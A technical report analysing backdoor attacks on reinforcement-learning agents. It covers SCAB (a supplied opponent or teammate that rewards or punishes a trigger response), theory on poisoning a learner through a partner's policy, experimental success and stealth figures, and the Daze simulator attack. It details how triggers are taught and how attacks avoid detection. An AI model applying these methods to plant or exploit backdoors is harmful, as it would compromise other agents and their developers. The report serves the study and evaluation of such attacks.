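The balance changes as the value network improves. The network learns from actual returns, so it starts to predict a high return as soon as the victim has complied. The prediction error then occurs at the moment of compliance instead of 30 steps later, and the response gets almost full credit. Schulman and colleagues describe the general effect, in which an accurate value function turns a delayed consequence into an immediate one.

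In practice, the value network's estimate would probably reflect the concession sooner than in this simplified account, for example when the opponent's paddle moves away from the ball. The calculation still shows why the losing policy has to lose quickly. If the points arrived after ten steps, training would credit the response with about 1.08 points, more than twice the loss it causes, even if the value network predicted none of them. A shorter delay also leaves less time for other events to obscure the connection between the response and the points.

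An attacker with little access can also influence a learner without rewarding it. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can only append messages to the victim's observation. This attacker can't hide any of the observation, affect the rewards or the course of the game, or see the victim's actions. Even so, the messages influenced how well victims learned, and could be used to control them after training. SCAB's attacker has no direct channel into the victim's observation, but it can see what the victim does and reward it.

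SCAB is also simpler than most opponent-shaping methods, in which one player tries to steer how another learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes two main approaches. In the first, the player builds the other player's learning rule into its own updates. LOLA is the best-known example. In the second, which includes M-FOS, the player learns from experience over many episodes how its actions change the other player. SCAB's supplied agent follows the same fixed rule in every game, while only the victim adapts.

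### Why long responses are hard to learn

The supplied agent can reward the backdoor action only after the victim has performed it, which at first happens by chance. An untrained victim that chooses at random between moving up, moving down and staying still will stay still four times in a row once in $3^4 = 81$ tries on average, and eight times in a row once in $3^8 = 6{,}561$ tries. After 10,000 triggers, it would have earned about 123 concessions for the four-step response but only one or two for the eight-step response. More available actions also lower the odds. If the victim chose among all six of Pong's actions and only the no-op counted, the four-step response would occur once in $6^4 = 1{,}296$ tries.

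Incomplete responses earn nothing, so the beginning of the sequence is especially hard to learn. In the invented example, suppose that each idle step reduces the victim's score by 0.125 points. A victim that has already stood still for three steps gains 1.48 points by doing so once more, so it will quickly learn the last step. But after the first idle step, a victim that still chooses at random will complete the remaining three only once in 27 tries. That first step therefore brings it an average of 0.05 points, less than the 0.125 points it loses.

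The victim therefore tends to learn the last steps of the sequence first. Beginning a response becomes worthwhile only once the victim reliably finishes those it has begun. Until then, training discourages the first step, so the victim begins fewer responses and gets fewer chances to learn the rest. With eight steps at the same penalty and the same reward, training initially discourages the first five.

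The victim also becomes less likely to find the response by chance as its play improves. A beginner stands still at random moments, even when the ball is coming towards it, which an experienced player rarely does. If the victim becomes competent before it has found the response, it may seldom try it when the attacker most wants it to. DQN explores randomly throughout training, which leaves some chance of finding the response, but long runs of random actions are rare.

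The victim's memory also limits how long the trigger and response can be. Liu and colleagues gave their victims ten frames. If a four-step trigger is followed by a four-step response, the trigger began seven steps before the response's last step and is still in view. If the response lasts eight steps, the trigger began eleven steps before the last one and is partly out of view. A CNN would then have to distinguish responding to a trigger from having stood still for a while using only the remaining frames, though an LSTM could retain information from earlier ones.

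### Using the backdoor after deployment

After training, the developer deploys the victim without the supplied agent. The attacker no longer needs the losing policy, the detector or access to the developer's system. Any opponent who knows the trigger can use it, and a human player could do so by hand.

This opponent doesn't reward the response, so in the invented example the victim now loses 0.5 points by complying. It complies anyway, because developers usually stop updating the policy before deployment, and a fixed policy can't learn that the rewards have ended. A victim that kept learning from new games would gradually lower its estimate of the backdoor action's value, but only if it encountered the trigger often enough.

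The opponent also gives up four steps of its own play to show the trigger, so whether the trigger is worthwhile depends on timing. Suppose the ball will reach the victim's side in six steps. The opponent stands still for the first four, which does it little harm because the ball is moving away from it. The victim then freezes from the fifth step to the eighth and can't adjust its paddle when the ball arrives. If the opponent uses the same trigger while the ball is flying towards its own side, it may miss the ball before the victim's response has any effect.

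Choosing the moment is the task of the trigger network, the extra network that Liu and colleagues give the later opponent. In principle, such a network has to estimate one difference:

$$\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,\text{opponent's return} \mid \text{trigger now}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\text{opponent's return} \mid \text{play on}\,]$$

The opponent should show the trigger when $\Delta(s)$ is clearly positive. $\Delta(s)$ depends on how reliably the victim responds and how quickly it recovers. Each trigger is less valuable if the victim freezes only half the time.

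The trigger proportion is the share of time steps that the opponent spends on trigger moves, and it measures how much the opponent uses the backdoor. An opponent that shows a four-step trigger once every 40 steps has a trigger proportion of 10%. If two opponents do equal damage, the one with the lower proportion has timed its triggers better.

### Teammates, larger games and continuous actions

The scheme needs a change when the supplied agent is the victim's teammate. Teammates often share their reward, so the supplied agent can't reward the victim by losing. For cooperative games, Liu and colleagues instead have the supplied agent punish the victim for not complying. After the trigger, it plays normally if the victim carries out the backdoor action and badly otherwise.

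With the numbers from the invented example, the victim still loses 0.5 points by complying, and it now loses 2 points 30 steps later if it ignores the trigger, which is equivalent to 1.48 points at the time of the decision. Complying is again better by 0.98 points. But the victim now loses points whatever it does, whereas a trigger from an opponent gives it a chance to gain points.

Early in training, an opponent that rewards compliance rarely has to act, because an untrained victim rarely complies, while a teammate that punishes non-compliance has to punish after 80 of 81 triggers. With ten triggers per game and a punishment of two points, the team would lose nearly 20 points per game. As the victim learns to comply, the punishments stop and the teammate seems to improve. A developer who tested the teammate with an untrained partner would have good reason to reject it.

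Volleyball Pong, a game for two teams of two, allows both versions of the attack. According to the Farama Foundation's *Volleyball Pong* page, every member of a team gets the same reward, +1 for scoring a point and −1 for conceding one. The attacker learns the victim's rewards only because a supplied teammate receives the same ones, and the teammate can therefore measure a punishment exactly. A team also loses a point if its server waits more than two seconds, so a supplied teammate can legally punish the victim simply by delaying its serve.

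The supplied agent has less control over the game when there are more players. In Volleyball Pong, a supplied agent playing against the victim can let a ball through, but its honest partner may still save it, which delays the concession. In the invented example, a delay of 100 steps instead of 30 would reduce the concession's value to 0.73 points, which still exceeds the loss of 0.5. The detector also has to distinguish the victim's moves from those of the other players.

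It can also be harder for the supplied agent to track how much reward it has conceded to the victim. In Volleyball Pong, when the supplied agent's team lets the ball through, the victim's team gets the point, whichever player made the mistake. In a free-for-all, a point the supplied agent loses might go to a third player. Its running total would then overstate the victim's reward, and it could stop conceding points before the victim had earned any.

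Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, need a different definition of compliance. A victim will almost never choose exactly the same angle as the attacker, so the attacker has to accept a range of values, and the detector has to estimate a number instead of choosing from a short list. The wider the range, the more often a beginner complies by chance. If it covers a third of all possible angles, a driver who steers at random stays within it for four steps once in 81 tries, as in the Pong example. If it covers a tenth, the chance falls to one in 10,000. A wide range is easier to teach but gives the attacker less precise control over what the victim will do.

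## Can a training partner force any behaviour it wants?

An attacker who controls only the victim's opponent or teammate can't force every behaviour. Some behaviour earns the victim so little reward that nothing the other player can legally do makes it the victim's best choice. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied when such an attacker can succeed. They call the method implicit poisoning because the attacker changes the victim's effective environment only through the other player's behaviour. Their attacker uses no trigger and tries to dictate the victim's whole policy, a more ambitious goal than SCAB's.

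### The smallest change that works

The partner, which may be an opponent or a teammate, has a usual policy $\pi_0$. The attacker replaces it with another policy $\pi$, and the victim then trains against $\pi$ until its own policy is close to the best reply. The attacker needs no access to that training. To stay inconspicuous, the attacker looks for the smallest change that has the desired effect:

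$$\min_{\pi}\; \text{Cost}(\pi, \pi_0) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Opt}_\epsilon(\pi) \subseteq \Pi^{\text{tar}}(\pi)$$

In the simplest version, the cost is the sum of the changes in the partner's action probabilities over all states. The set $\text{Opt}_\epsilon(\pi)$ contains every deterministic victim policy whose return against $\pi$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The set $\Pi^{\text{tar}}(\pi)$ contains every policy that matches the target policy in all the states the victim reaches by following it.

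This condition is strict because every near-optimal reply has to match the target, since a victim that trains imperfectly might settle on any of them. The larger $\epsilon$ is, the wider the margin by which the target has to beat the alternatives.

### A game with one move

A small game shows why the attacker may fail. The partner plays $a$ or $b$, and the victim can play $a$, play $b$ or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the partner's move, $r$ for doing nothing (with $r$ between 0 and 1), and 0 otherwise. The partner usually plays $a$, so the victim's best reply is $a$. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

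If the partner plays $a$ with probability $p$, the victim's expected rewards are

$$a:\; p, \qquad b:\; 1-p, \qquad \text{nothing}:\; r$$

Doing nothing wins by a margin of $\epsilon$ only if it beats the better of the other two actions by that much:

$$r \ge \max(p,\, 1-p) + \epsilon$$

The larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is at least 0.5, so the attack is possible only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$. It also requires an unpredictable partner, because a victim that knows the partner's move can match it and earn 1.

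With $r = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, any $p$ between 0.35 and 0.65 works. The partner plays $b$ least often at $p = 0.65$, where it plays $b$ 35% of the time. With $r = 0.4$, no value of $p$ works, because the victim can choose $a$ or $b$ with equal probability and earn 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.4, whatever the partner does.

An attacker who can edit rewards has no such difficulty. They leave the partner alone and raise $r$ to $1 + \epsilon$.

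### Less power than editing rewards

An attacker who edits rewards can change the payoff of one action without changing the others. A training partner has to choose one mix of moves in each state, and that mix affects the payoffs of all the victim's actions. In the tiny game, playing $b$ more often makes $a$ less attractive but $b$ more attractive. The partner also can't create rewards that the rules don't contain.

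Mohammadi and colleagues compare their attacker with those in earlier work:

| What the attacker controls | Can they always force the target policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards, without limits | Yes |
| Rewards, within a fixed range | No |
| Transitions only | No |
| Rewards and transitions | Yes |
| The partner's policy only | No, and deciding whether they can is NP-hard |

An attacker who can change rewards by any amount can force a target policy by heavily penalising every departure from it, without changing the rewards the victim earns by following it. If rewards are bounded, the penalties may be too small, as in the game where the target action was worth 1 and the ordinary action 99. Attackers who control only transitions, such as the maker of a simulator, may fail because they can't freely choose which state follows another.

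More recent work also finds limits on reward editing. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. An attacker cannot force some target policies in this setting if their total changes must grow more slowly than the number of training episodes. When the exact target is unattainable, the paper suggests that the attacker could accept any policy from a set close to it.

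### Why it is hard to know whether an attack exists

A game with nine states and two actions in each has $2^9 = 512$ deterministic victim policies, so the target policy has to beat 511 others. But if the victim keeps returning to every state, the attacker only needs to compare the target with the nine policies that differ from it in a single state, which makes a proposed attack easy to check.

Finding an attack is hard because the partner's moves change both the victim's reward in each state and how often the victim reaches that state. The conditions for success involve the product of these two quantities. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether any successful attack exists is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every game could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, including 3-SAT.

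3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause offers three options, such as "$x$, or $y$, or not $z$", and at least one has to hold. The proof turns any such list into a game:

1. Chance picks a clause.
2. The partner picks one of its three options.
3. The victim either collects the value of the variable in that option or leaves. If the option is $x$, the target policy is to collect, and leaving is worth the same as a value of 1. If the option is "not $x$", the target policy is to leave, which pays 0.
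4. If the victim collects, the partner decides whether the variable's value is above 1, which stands for true, or below 0, which stands for false.

The victim follows the target policy at $x$ only if the value of $x$ is above 1, and at "not $x$" only if that value is below 0. Both options lead to the same state, where the partner sets the value. Because the partner's policy depends only on the current state, it can't set a different value for each option. If it picks $x$ in one clause and "not $x$" in another, the victim will depart from the target in at least one of them. The partner succeeds only if it can pick an option from every clause without picking both a variable and its negation, which is possible exactly when the clauses have a solution.

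The attacker's problem is still NP-hard. However, Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, in October 2026. The hypothesis is therefore no longer a reason to conclude that the attacker's problem takes exponential time.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all games, but some kinds of game are easy. If the partner affects the victim's rewards but not which state comes next, and the victim keeps returning to every state, the conditions become linear. Standard optimization software can then find the attack that requires the least effort or show that none exists.

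The proof also assumes that the partner has no memory. A partner that remembered its choice could set a high value after picking $x$ and a low one after picking "not $x$". The construction would fail in that case, though the problem might still be hard for other reasons. SCAB's supplied agent has memory, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### How much the partner has to change

A small change in the partner's behaviour can have only a small effect on the victim. If the partner's action probabilities in a state change by a total of 0.1, the victim's average reward for any action there changes by at most 0.1 times the largest reward in the game. From this and a similar limit on transitions, Mohammadi and colleagues derived a minimum cost for any successful attack:

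$$\text{Cost} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{\chi}{R_{\max} + \gamma V_{\max}}$$

Here $\chi$ is the most the victim could gain by departing from the target behaviour while the partner plays as usual, counting only states that the victim reaches however the partner plays. $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute state value when the partner plays as usual and the victim follows the target policy. The more the victim would normally lose by following the target behaviour, the more the partner has to change its own.

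The cost also has an upper limit in games where the partner doesn't affect transitions and the victim keeps returning to every state. The attacker first finds the partner policy that favours the target most clearly, then blends just enough of it into the usual policy. If the blend contains a share $\beta$ of the attacking policy and the game has $|S|$ states, the cost is at most $2\beta|S|$.

The tiny game shows how loose these limits can be. With $r = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the smallest successful attack changes the action probabilities by a total of 0.7, lowering that of $a$ by 0.35 and raising that of $b$ by 0.35. The lower limit is only 0.15. For the upper limit, the most favourable partner tosses a coin, and the blend needs 70% of that policy. This blend is the smallest successful attack, but the formula gives 1.4. The total change in a one-state game cannot exceed 2, so the range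 from 0.15 to 1.4 is of little practical use to an attacker.

### What the experiments showed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested one search method on small games whose rules the attacker knows completely. In Navigation, which has nine states, both players choose left or right. The victim earns 5 if they match and loses 5 if they don't, with bonuses in some states. The partner usually goes left, and the attacker wants the victim always to go right. In Inventory Management, the victim stocks a warehouse and the partner creates the demand. The attacker wants the victim to restock to seven items each time.

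The search found attacks with a much lower attack cost than simply having the partner always go right or always demand seven items. At the reported speeds, a full run took about 8 seconds for Navigation and a minute and a half for Inventory Management on a laptop, so NP-hardness doesn't make the search impractical in games this small. Attacks became harder when the victim was further from optimal and when the partner followed the attacker's policy only part of the time. Some searches found no attack, which doesn't prove that none existed.

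A second method alternates between training a neural network for the partner and one for a simulated victim. The researchers tested it on two games in which the victim earns more the closer it gets to a goal. In 1D Push, the players move along a line 5 units long with the goal at 3, and the attacker wants the victim to stop between 2.25 and 2.75. The players can't pass through each other, so the partner can stand in the way. In 2D Push, the victim could walk around the partner, so the researchers added a penalty for coming too close to it. Increasing this penalty made attacks take less effort and succeed more often.

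With enough weight on forcing the target, the neural method brought victims closer to the target policy than random or hand-written partners did in both Push games. It had no clear advantage in Navigation. The researchers built or adapted all four games, and in each one the partner strongly influences the victim's reward. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can find good attacks where the partner has that influence, but not how common such influence is in the games developers use.

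### Why SCAB can still succeed

In SCAB, the victim learns ordinary play because that wins games, so the attacker doesn't need to force a whole policy. The supplied agent only has to make a short response to the trigger worthwhile, which it can do by giving up points later.

Repeating the tiny game shows how much this helps. This extension is an inference from the one-move example and not a result of Mohammadi and colleagues. Take $r = 0.4$, for which the attack was impossible. In some rounds the partner gives a signal and tosses a coin between $a$ and $b$. If the victim does nothing, the partner plays $a$ in the next round, and the victim can match it and earn 1. Otherwise the partner tosses a coin again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two rounds are worth

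$$\text{nothing}:\; 0.4 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.39, \qquad a \text{ or } b:\; 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx 1.00$$

Doing nothing is now the better reply, even though the rules and $r$ are the same as before.

The partner still can't make the victim do nothing in every round, because the victim would get only 0.4 per round and a coin toss guarantees it 0.5. Even if it got 1 in every other round, the victim's average would fall below 0.5 if it had to do nothing in more than five rounds out of six. Similarly, SCAB's supplied agent can reward a Pong player for standing still for four steps, but not for a whole game, because the agent would have no points left to concede.

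Success also means something different in the two attacks. In Mohammadi and colleagues' problem, the attack fails if even one near-optimal reply departs from the target, but SCAB's attacker can profit from a victim that responds to only a third of the triggers.

### Which games give a partner enough influence?

The partner's influence depends on how much more reward it can give the victim for complying than the victim could get anyway. That difference may shrink as the victim improves. In Liu and colleagues' clean Pong runs, a victim trained using PPO with a CNN averaged a return of 18.9 out of a possible 21. A supplied agent could add only about two points per game to such a victim's return, although it could also let the victim score sooner.

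Liu and colleagues rank their three main games by how closely the players' actions affect each other, from Pong through Surround to Boxing, and argue that closer interaction helps the attack. For victims that used PPO with an LSTM, trigger success rates rose in that order, from 48.0% to 83.2% to 91.3%. With a CNN, the rates were 34.4%, 67.3% and 35.0%, so victims were hardly more vulnerable in Boxing than in Pong. Close interaction alone is evidently not enough for a high success rate, and in Boxing the victim's memory seems to matter a great deal. The three games also differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish how much closer interaction helps.

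The developer's choice of reward can also give other players influence over an agent, as the penalty in 2D Push did. A self-driving agent that loses reward whenever another car comes too close would probably be exposed in the same way, because any nearby driver could cause or avoid the penalty. Two agents that heat separate buildings don't affect each other's rewards, so a supplied agent there might be able to show a trigger but would have no legal action that would reward the response.

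## How well does the attack through a supplied opponent work in experiments?

SCAB can produce a backdoor that responds to more than nine triggers in ten, but only in the most favourable of the published settings. Liu and colleagues tested the attack mainly in three two-player Atari games: Pong, Surround and Boxing. They trained victims with PPO and with DQN, gave them either a convolutional network or an LSTM, and measured the results over 1,000 test episodes. These are the trigger success rates for PPO victims whose supplied opponent had a TIP of 3%:

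| Game | CNN | LSTM | Gain from LSTM, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 13.6 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 56.3 |

In three of the six cases, the victim responded to fewer than half of the triggers. Even the lowest response rate is far above what random play would produce. A fairer baseline, however, is how often a clean victim stands still after the same moves by the opponent, because a good Pong player may well leave its paddle still while the ball is moving away.

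### The headline result

The abstract on the conference's page for the paper reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% reduction in the victim's return. Both figures are for a single case, a Boxing victim trained using PPO with an LSTM. In the lay summary on the same page, Liu and colleagues omit "peak" and write that the backdoor can be activated over 90% of the time, which would lead readers who relied on it to badly overestimate the danger to a Pong agent.

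The return in Boxing is roughly the victim's points minus its opponent's. It fell 84%, from 82.6 to 13.1, when the opponent spent 30% of its time steps on trigger moves. This is very heavy use of the backdoor. If the trigger and the response each last four steps, as in Pong, the opponent starts a new trigger about every 13 steps. At a success rate of 91.3%, the victim then spends about 27% of the match carrying out the backdoor action.

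An opponent that spends so much time on trigger moves probably fights less effectively, which should help a victim without a backdoor. The victim's own responses are therefore the most likely cause of the fall in its return. Still, a return of 13.1 means that the victim outscored its opponent on average even at this rate of triggering, though by a small margin instead of a large one.

A less reliable backdoor gives an opponent much less control over the victim. Suppose a Pong player uses 10% of its steps to send triggers to the victim whose backdoor has a 34.4% success rate. The victim would stand still on command for about 3.4% of the game. Good timing could make those few steps damaging, but about two triggers would fail for every one that worked.

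### Memory and interaction

The CNN probably did much worse than the LSTM in Boxing because it had trouble using the information in its frames, not because it lacked the memory to recognize a trigger spread over several steps. Its ten frames were enough to hold a four-step trigger and a four-step response.

The LSTM did well in both Surround and Boxing, but the CNN did well only in Surround. The trails of walls in Surround may explain this difference, because the latest frame alone shows where the opponent has just been. In Boxing, a move leaves no mark on the screen once it is over, so a CNN has to recognize the trigger by comparing several frames, while an LSTM can build up the same evidence one step at a time.

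Pong leaves no trail either, but the LSTM reached only 48.0% in that game. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument about close interaction, but the supplied agent can also reward the victim sooner in Boxing than in Pong. In Boxing, it only has to stop defending itself, and each punch the victim lands scores at once. Close interaction and quick rewards occur together in these games, so the results cannot separate their effects.

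According to this explanation, a victim learns a reliable backdoor if it can both recognize the trigger and collect the reward soon afterwards. The explanation is an inference from six numbers. A simple, direct test would be to erase the trails from the Surround victim's view, which should hurt the CNN much more than the LSTM if the explanation is right.

### How much do the results vary between runs?

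A thousand test episodes are enough to measure the attack's success rate against one trained victim precisely. Even if each episode supplied only one independent trigger, the standard error of a 34.4% success rate would be about 1.5 percentage points. Training adds more uncertainty than this, because the same algorithm can produce quite different agents from different random starting points.

An attack's success rate can vary widely between victims trained in the same way. Rathbun and colleagues trained five victims for each attack and task. In Intersection, where a small robot has to cross a junction without hitting another one, the TrojDRL attack had an average success rate of 65.5% with a standard deviation of 21.9 points. An attacker who trained only one victim there might have concluded that the attack worked nearly always, or less than half the time.

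SCAB's own results give reason for similar caution. Liu and colleagues compared different patterns for the trigger and the response, and the same pair of patterns appears in two of their comparisons in Pong, with a success rate of 67.3% in one and 39.7% in the other. The gap of 27.6 points may come from a changed setting or from chance in training. It is about twice the apparent benefit of an LSTM in Pong and well above the benefit in Surround, and only the LSTM's effect in Boxing is clearly larger.

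The same gap makes it hard to say which patterns work best. If one pattern beats another by 15 points, the attacker cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the pattern is better or its training run was lucky.

Liu and colleagues also tried to learn when to inject triggers instead of injecting them at random, but success rates at test were only 12% to 26%. A possible reason is that, with a learned schedule, the victim sees the trigger in only a narrow range of situations. It can then learn to respond in those situations without learning that the trigger matters everywhere. With random timing, the trigger is the only thing the rewarded situations have in common.

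### Comparison with more powerful attacks

BACKDOORL, whose attacker builds the victim's policy directly, reached a success rate of 93.6% in Liu and colleagues' comparison. SCAB's best rate is only 2.3 points lower, which is impressive for an attacker who never touches the victim's network, but that rate is for one victim, the Boxing agent with an LSTM. An attacker who builds the policy can copy the response into it in any game, whereas a SCAB attacker has to find a reward large enough to teach it.

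The other attack in the comparison, TrojDRL, has an easier task, because its victim has to choose only one action, while SCAB's Pong victim has to complete four in a row. If each move succeeded independently with probability $q$, the rate for the whole response would be $q^4$. The Pong results then imply

$$q_{\text{CNN}} = 0.344^{1/4} \approx 0.77, \qquad q_{\text{LSTM}} = 0.480^{1/4} \approx 0.83$$

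so the victims were less erratic than the rates for the whole sequence suggest. They still fell short of TrojDRL on this more generous measure. When Rathbun and colleagues tested TrojDRL against PPO agents in four other Atari games, its success rates ranged from 88.2% to 98.6%. The games and training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. It does suggest that giving up access to the victim's rewards and observations costs SCAB's attacker a good deal of reliability in Pong, and little or none in the best Boxing case.

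### What does 3% of the training data mean?

According to the lay summary, the attacker corrupts "just 3%" of the training data. This figure is the TIP, but in the paper's pseudo-code the TIP is the probability that the supplied agent starts a trigger at each step of normal play. On average, about 33 steps of normal play therefore come before each trigger. The trigger then takes four steps in Pong, and the supplied agent watches the victim for another four.

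If $p$ is the TIP and the victim never complies, trigger moves take up

$$\frac{4}{1/p + 4 + 4}$$

of the game. At $p = 0.03$ this is 9.7%. The steps in which the victim is supposed to respond take up as much again, and any deliberate losing comes on top. The next table includes an invented concession of 30 steps for every trigger, to show what happens once the victim always complies.

| TIP | Normal steps per trigger | Trigger steps, no compliance | Trigger and response steps, no compliance | All steps outside normal play, full compliance |
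|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3.7% | 7.4% | 28% |
| 3% | 33 | 9.7% | 19.4% | 53% |

So at a setting of 3%, the supplied agent may spend more than half of its time on the attack by the end of training. The share depends on how long its concessions last. Trigger steps alone would make up 3% of a game without concessions if the TIP were about 0.8%.

The lower figure, 3%, accurately describes the share of decisions in normal play at which the supplied agent begins a trigger. One can also argue about whether any of this experience is corrupt, since every move in SCAB is legal and every reward is real. But readers who know other backdoor attacks will take a percentage of training data to mean a percentage of steps, which is how Rathbun and colleagues count. In their Atari experiments, the Daze attack put its trigger into 0.3% of steps and altered at most a further 0.23%. Counted the same way,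 SCAB's trigger steps alone are about eighteen times as frequent as all the steps Daze triggered or altered.

The difference also matters for the Boxing result, where the TIP was 3% and the trigger proportion was 30%. The trigger proportion counts steps. With four-step triggers and few concessions, the victim saw trigger moves in nearly 10% of its training steps, so the later opponent used them about three times as often as the victim had seen them in training, rather than the ten times that the two percentages suggest.

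### How stealthy is SCAB?

In Pong, the clean test return of the PPO victim with a CNN fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at a TIP of 3%. If the victim wins every game with 21 points, its opponent's average score rises from 2.1 to 5.7. The victim still wins comfortably, but the drop is noticeable, and the backdoor is unreliable because this kind of victim failed to respond to about two in three triggers.

Liu and colleagues also tested SCAB in four-player games, cooperative games and games with continuous actions. Outside the three main games, the damage to clean play is especially clear in Simple Push, where one player tries to reach a spot and the other tries to keep it away. The victim loses reward according to its distance from the spot, so its return is negative even when it plays well. At a TIP of 3%, its return with no trigger shown worsened from −24.4 to −42.7, which is a three-quarters increase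 in its losses.

A drop in clean return looks more suspicious when clean agents vary little. Rathbun and colleagues call a different attack "easily detectable" because it lowered the clean return in Intersection from 238.4 to 158.6. Clean agents there had a standard deviation of only 2.1, so even a 19% fall, the size of SCAB's in Pong, would stand out. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, clean agents averaged 2,085 with a standard deviation of 287. A 19% fall there would be about 1.4 standard deviations, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

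Liu and colleagues offer a table as proof of stealth, but it uses a TIP of 1%, while the best success rates come from a TIP of 3%. An attacker cannot combine the damage from one setting with the stealth of the other. Even at 1%, Surround episodes lengthened from 1,241 steps to 1,837, an increase of 48%, although the victims' returns were similar. Training programs commonly log episode length next to the return, so a developer could see this change without any special tool.

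Liu and colleagues reply that a defender has no clean run for comparison. A developer who trains one Pong agent against the supplied opponent sees a return of 15.3 and doesn't know that 18.9 was possible. The same goes for the 1,837 steps in Surround. Their point is reasonable, particularly for a private game that nobody else has trained agents to play.

This reply is weaker for a developer who has already trained earlier versions of the agent, or who works on a public game with known results. Anyone with a second opponent can also train another victim for comparison, though this requires another training run, and the two results may differ because one opponent is stronger. The reply establishes that a developer may fail to recognize the damage. But Rathbun and colleagues define stealth by comparing the victim's value with a clean agent's, so the losses in Pong and Simple Push still count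 against SCAB.

### Would other training opponents weaken the backdoor?

Many developers train an agent against several opponents so that it doesn't learn the quirks of one. Liu and colleagues state that SCAB still works when the victim is trained this way, and refer readers to two appendices. One covers fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training a finished victim, and the other covers four-player games. Neither includes an experiment in which the victim trains against a varied pool of opponents, so no published experiment supports the claim, which this report repeated earlier.

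A four-player game is a poor substitute for a pool of opponents, because if the malicious agent plays in every game, the victim never trains without it. In a pool of five opponents, the malicious one might appear in only a fifth of the games. The victim would then see fewer deliberate triggers and, more importantly, might see accidental ones from honest players who don't reward it for responding.

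The invented Pong example from earlier shows how much this could matter. Complying costs the victim 0.5 points, and the concession is worth 1.48 points at the time of the decision. If only a share $m$ of the apparent triggers leads to a concession, complying is worth

$$1.48\,m - 0.5$$

which is positive only when $m$ is above about 34%. Suppose that the supplied agent shows ten deliberate triggers per game, and each honest opponent happens to keep its paddle still for four steps ten times per game. With one honest opponent in the pool, half of the triggers pay and complying gains the victim 0.24 points. With four honest opponents, a fifth of them pay and complying loses it 0.20 points. (The supplied agent's own accidental pauses would lower both figures.)

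The victim might avoid this loss by learning to recognize the supplied agent's style and complying only with that agent. But such a backdoor would be of little use after deployment, when someone else shows the trigger. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that honest opponents seldom show by accident. A stationary paddle is a risky choice if the developer uses a large pool of opponents. An experiment that varies the proportion of honest opponents would show how serious the problem is, and it would need no new method.

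### Has anyone replicated SCAB?

No one seems to have published an independent replication of SCAB. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning, examined 14,664 cases with three random seeds per setting. It cites SCAB but tests four other attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, all of which alter the victim's training data. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) also describes SCAB, but the triggers it uses for opponents' moves follow BACKDOORL.

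Ma and colleagues studied plasticity interventions, which help a network keep learning during long training, and their results are a reason to replicate the attack in a more modern training set-up. When the attacker planted the backdoor while the victim was learning from scratch, as SCAB does, the interventions changed trigger success only modestly. The largest effect was an 8.84% reduction from layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. But in two tasks with rare rewards, layer normalization reduced the backdoored agents' clean performance by more than 30%, although it made almost no difference to agents without a backdoor.

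They suggest that ordinary play depends on many parameters working together, while a backdoor needs only a few and recovers quickly when something disturbs it. If SCAB behaves the same way, a developer who uses layer normalization might get a victim that still responds to the trigger but plays visibly worse.

Results for backdoors also transfer poorly between kinds of task. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% in all four Atari games. When the team adapted it to continuous actions and tested it on three simulated robots, its success rate was between 0% and 7.5%. SleeperNets failed on the robots even though its attacker has far more access than SCAB's, so SCAB's Atari results are weak evidence of how well SCAB would work against a robot or a self-driving car.

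## Can a supplied simulator or training library implant a backdoor?

A malicious simulator can implant a backdoor more reliably than a supplied opponent, and it needs no access to the victim's rewards. A supplied opponent has to give up points to get the response the attacker wants. A simulator has an easier way to get that response because it controls what each action does. A tampered training library can also implant a backdoor, though less consistently, and an attacker who edits the finished network can add one without any training.

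### How Daze works

Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze for simulators that leave the reward to the developer's own code. Imagine it in Pong, with a small mark in the corner of the screen as the trigger and standing still as the backdoor action. On most steps the simulator behaves normally. Occasionally, with a probability $\beta$ called the poisoning rate, it adds the mark to the frame it returns. What follows depends on the victim's next action:

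- If the victim stands still, the simulator discards that move and returns the same frame without the mark. The victim chooses again, and the game carries on from there.
- If the victim does anything else, the simulator plays random moves in its place for several steps. Rathbun and colleagues call the victim "dazed" during this time. A second mark on the frames distinguishes this state from ordinary play.

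Random moves usually go badly, so the developer's own reward code gives the agent a lower reward. The attacker can therefore use the simulator to punish disobedience without reading or changing any reward or knowing what the task is. SCAB, by contrast, requires the attacker to know roughly what earns the victim points.

Write $\delta(s)$ for the state $s$ with the trigger added and $\phi(s)$ for the same state with the dazed mark. The values of the victim's choices after a trigger are then

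$$Q(\delta(s), a^+) = V(s), \qquad Q(\delta(s), a) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim U(A)}\left[\,r + \gamma V(\phi(s'))\,\right] \;\text{ for } a \ne a^+$$

where $U(A)$ picks each action with equal probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the position is worth 1.2 points to the victim and that eight random moves would cost it 0.3. Ignoring the trigger leaves it with 0.9, while obeying leaves it with 1.2. In practice the discarded move uses up one time step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 obeying is worth about 1.19. Complying is still clearly better.

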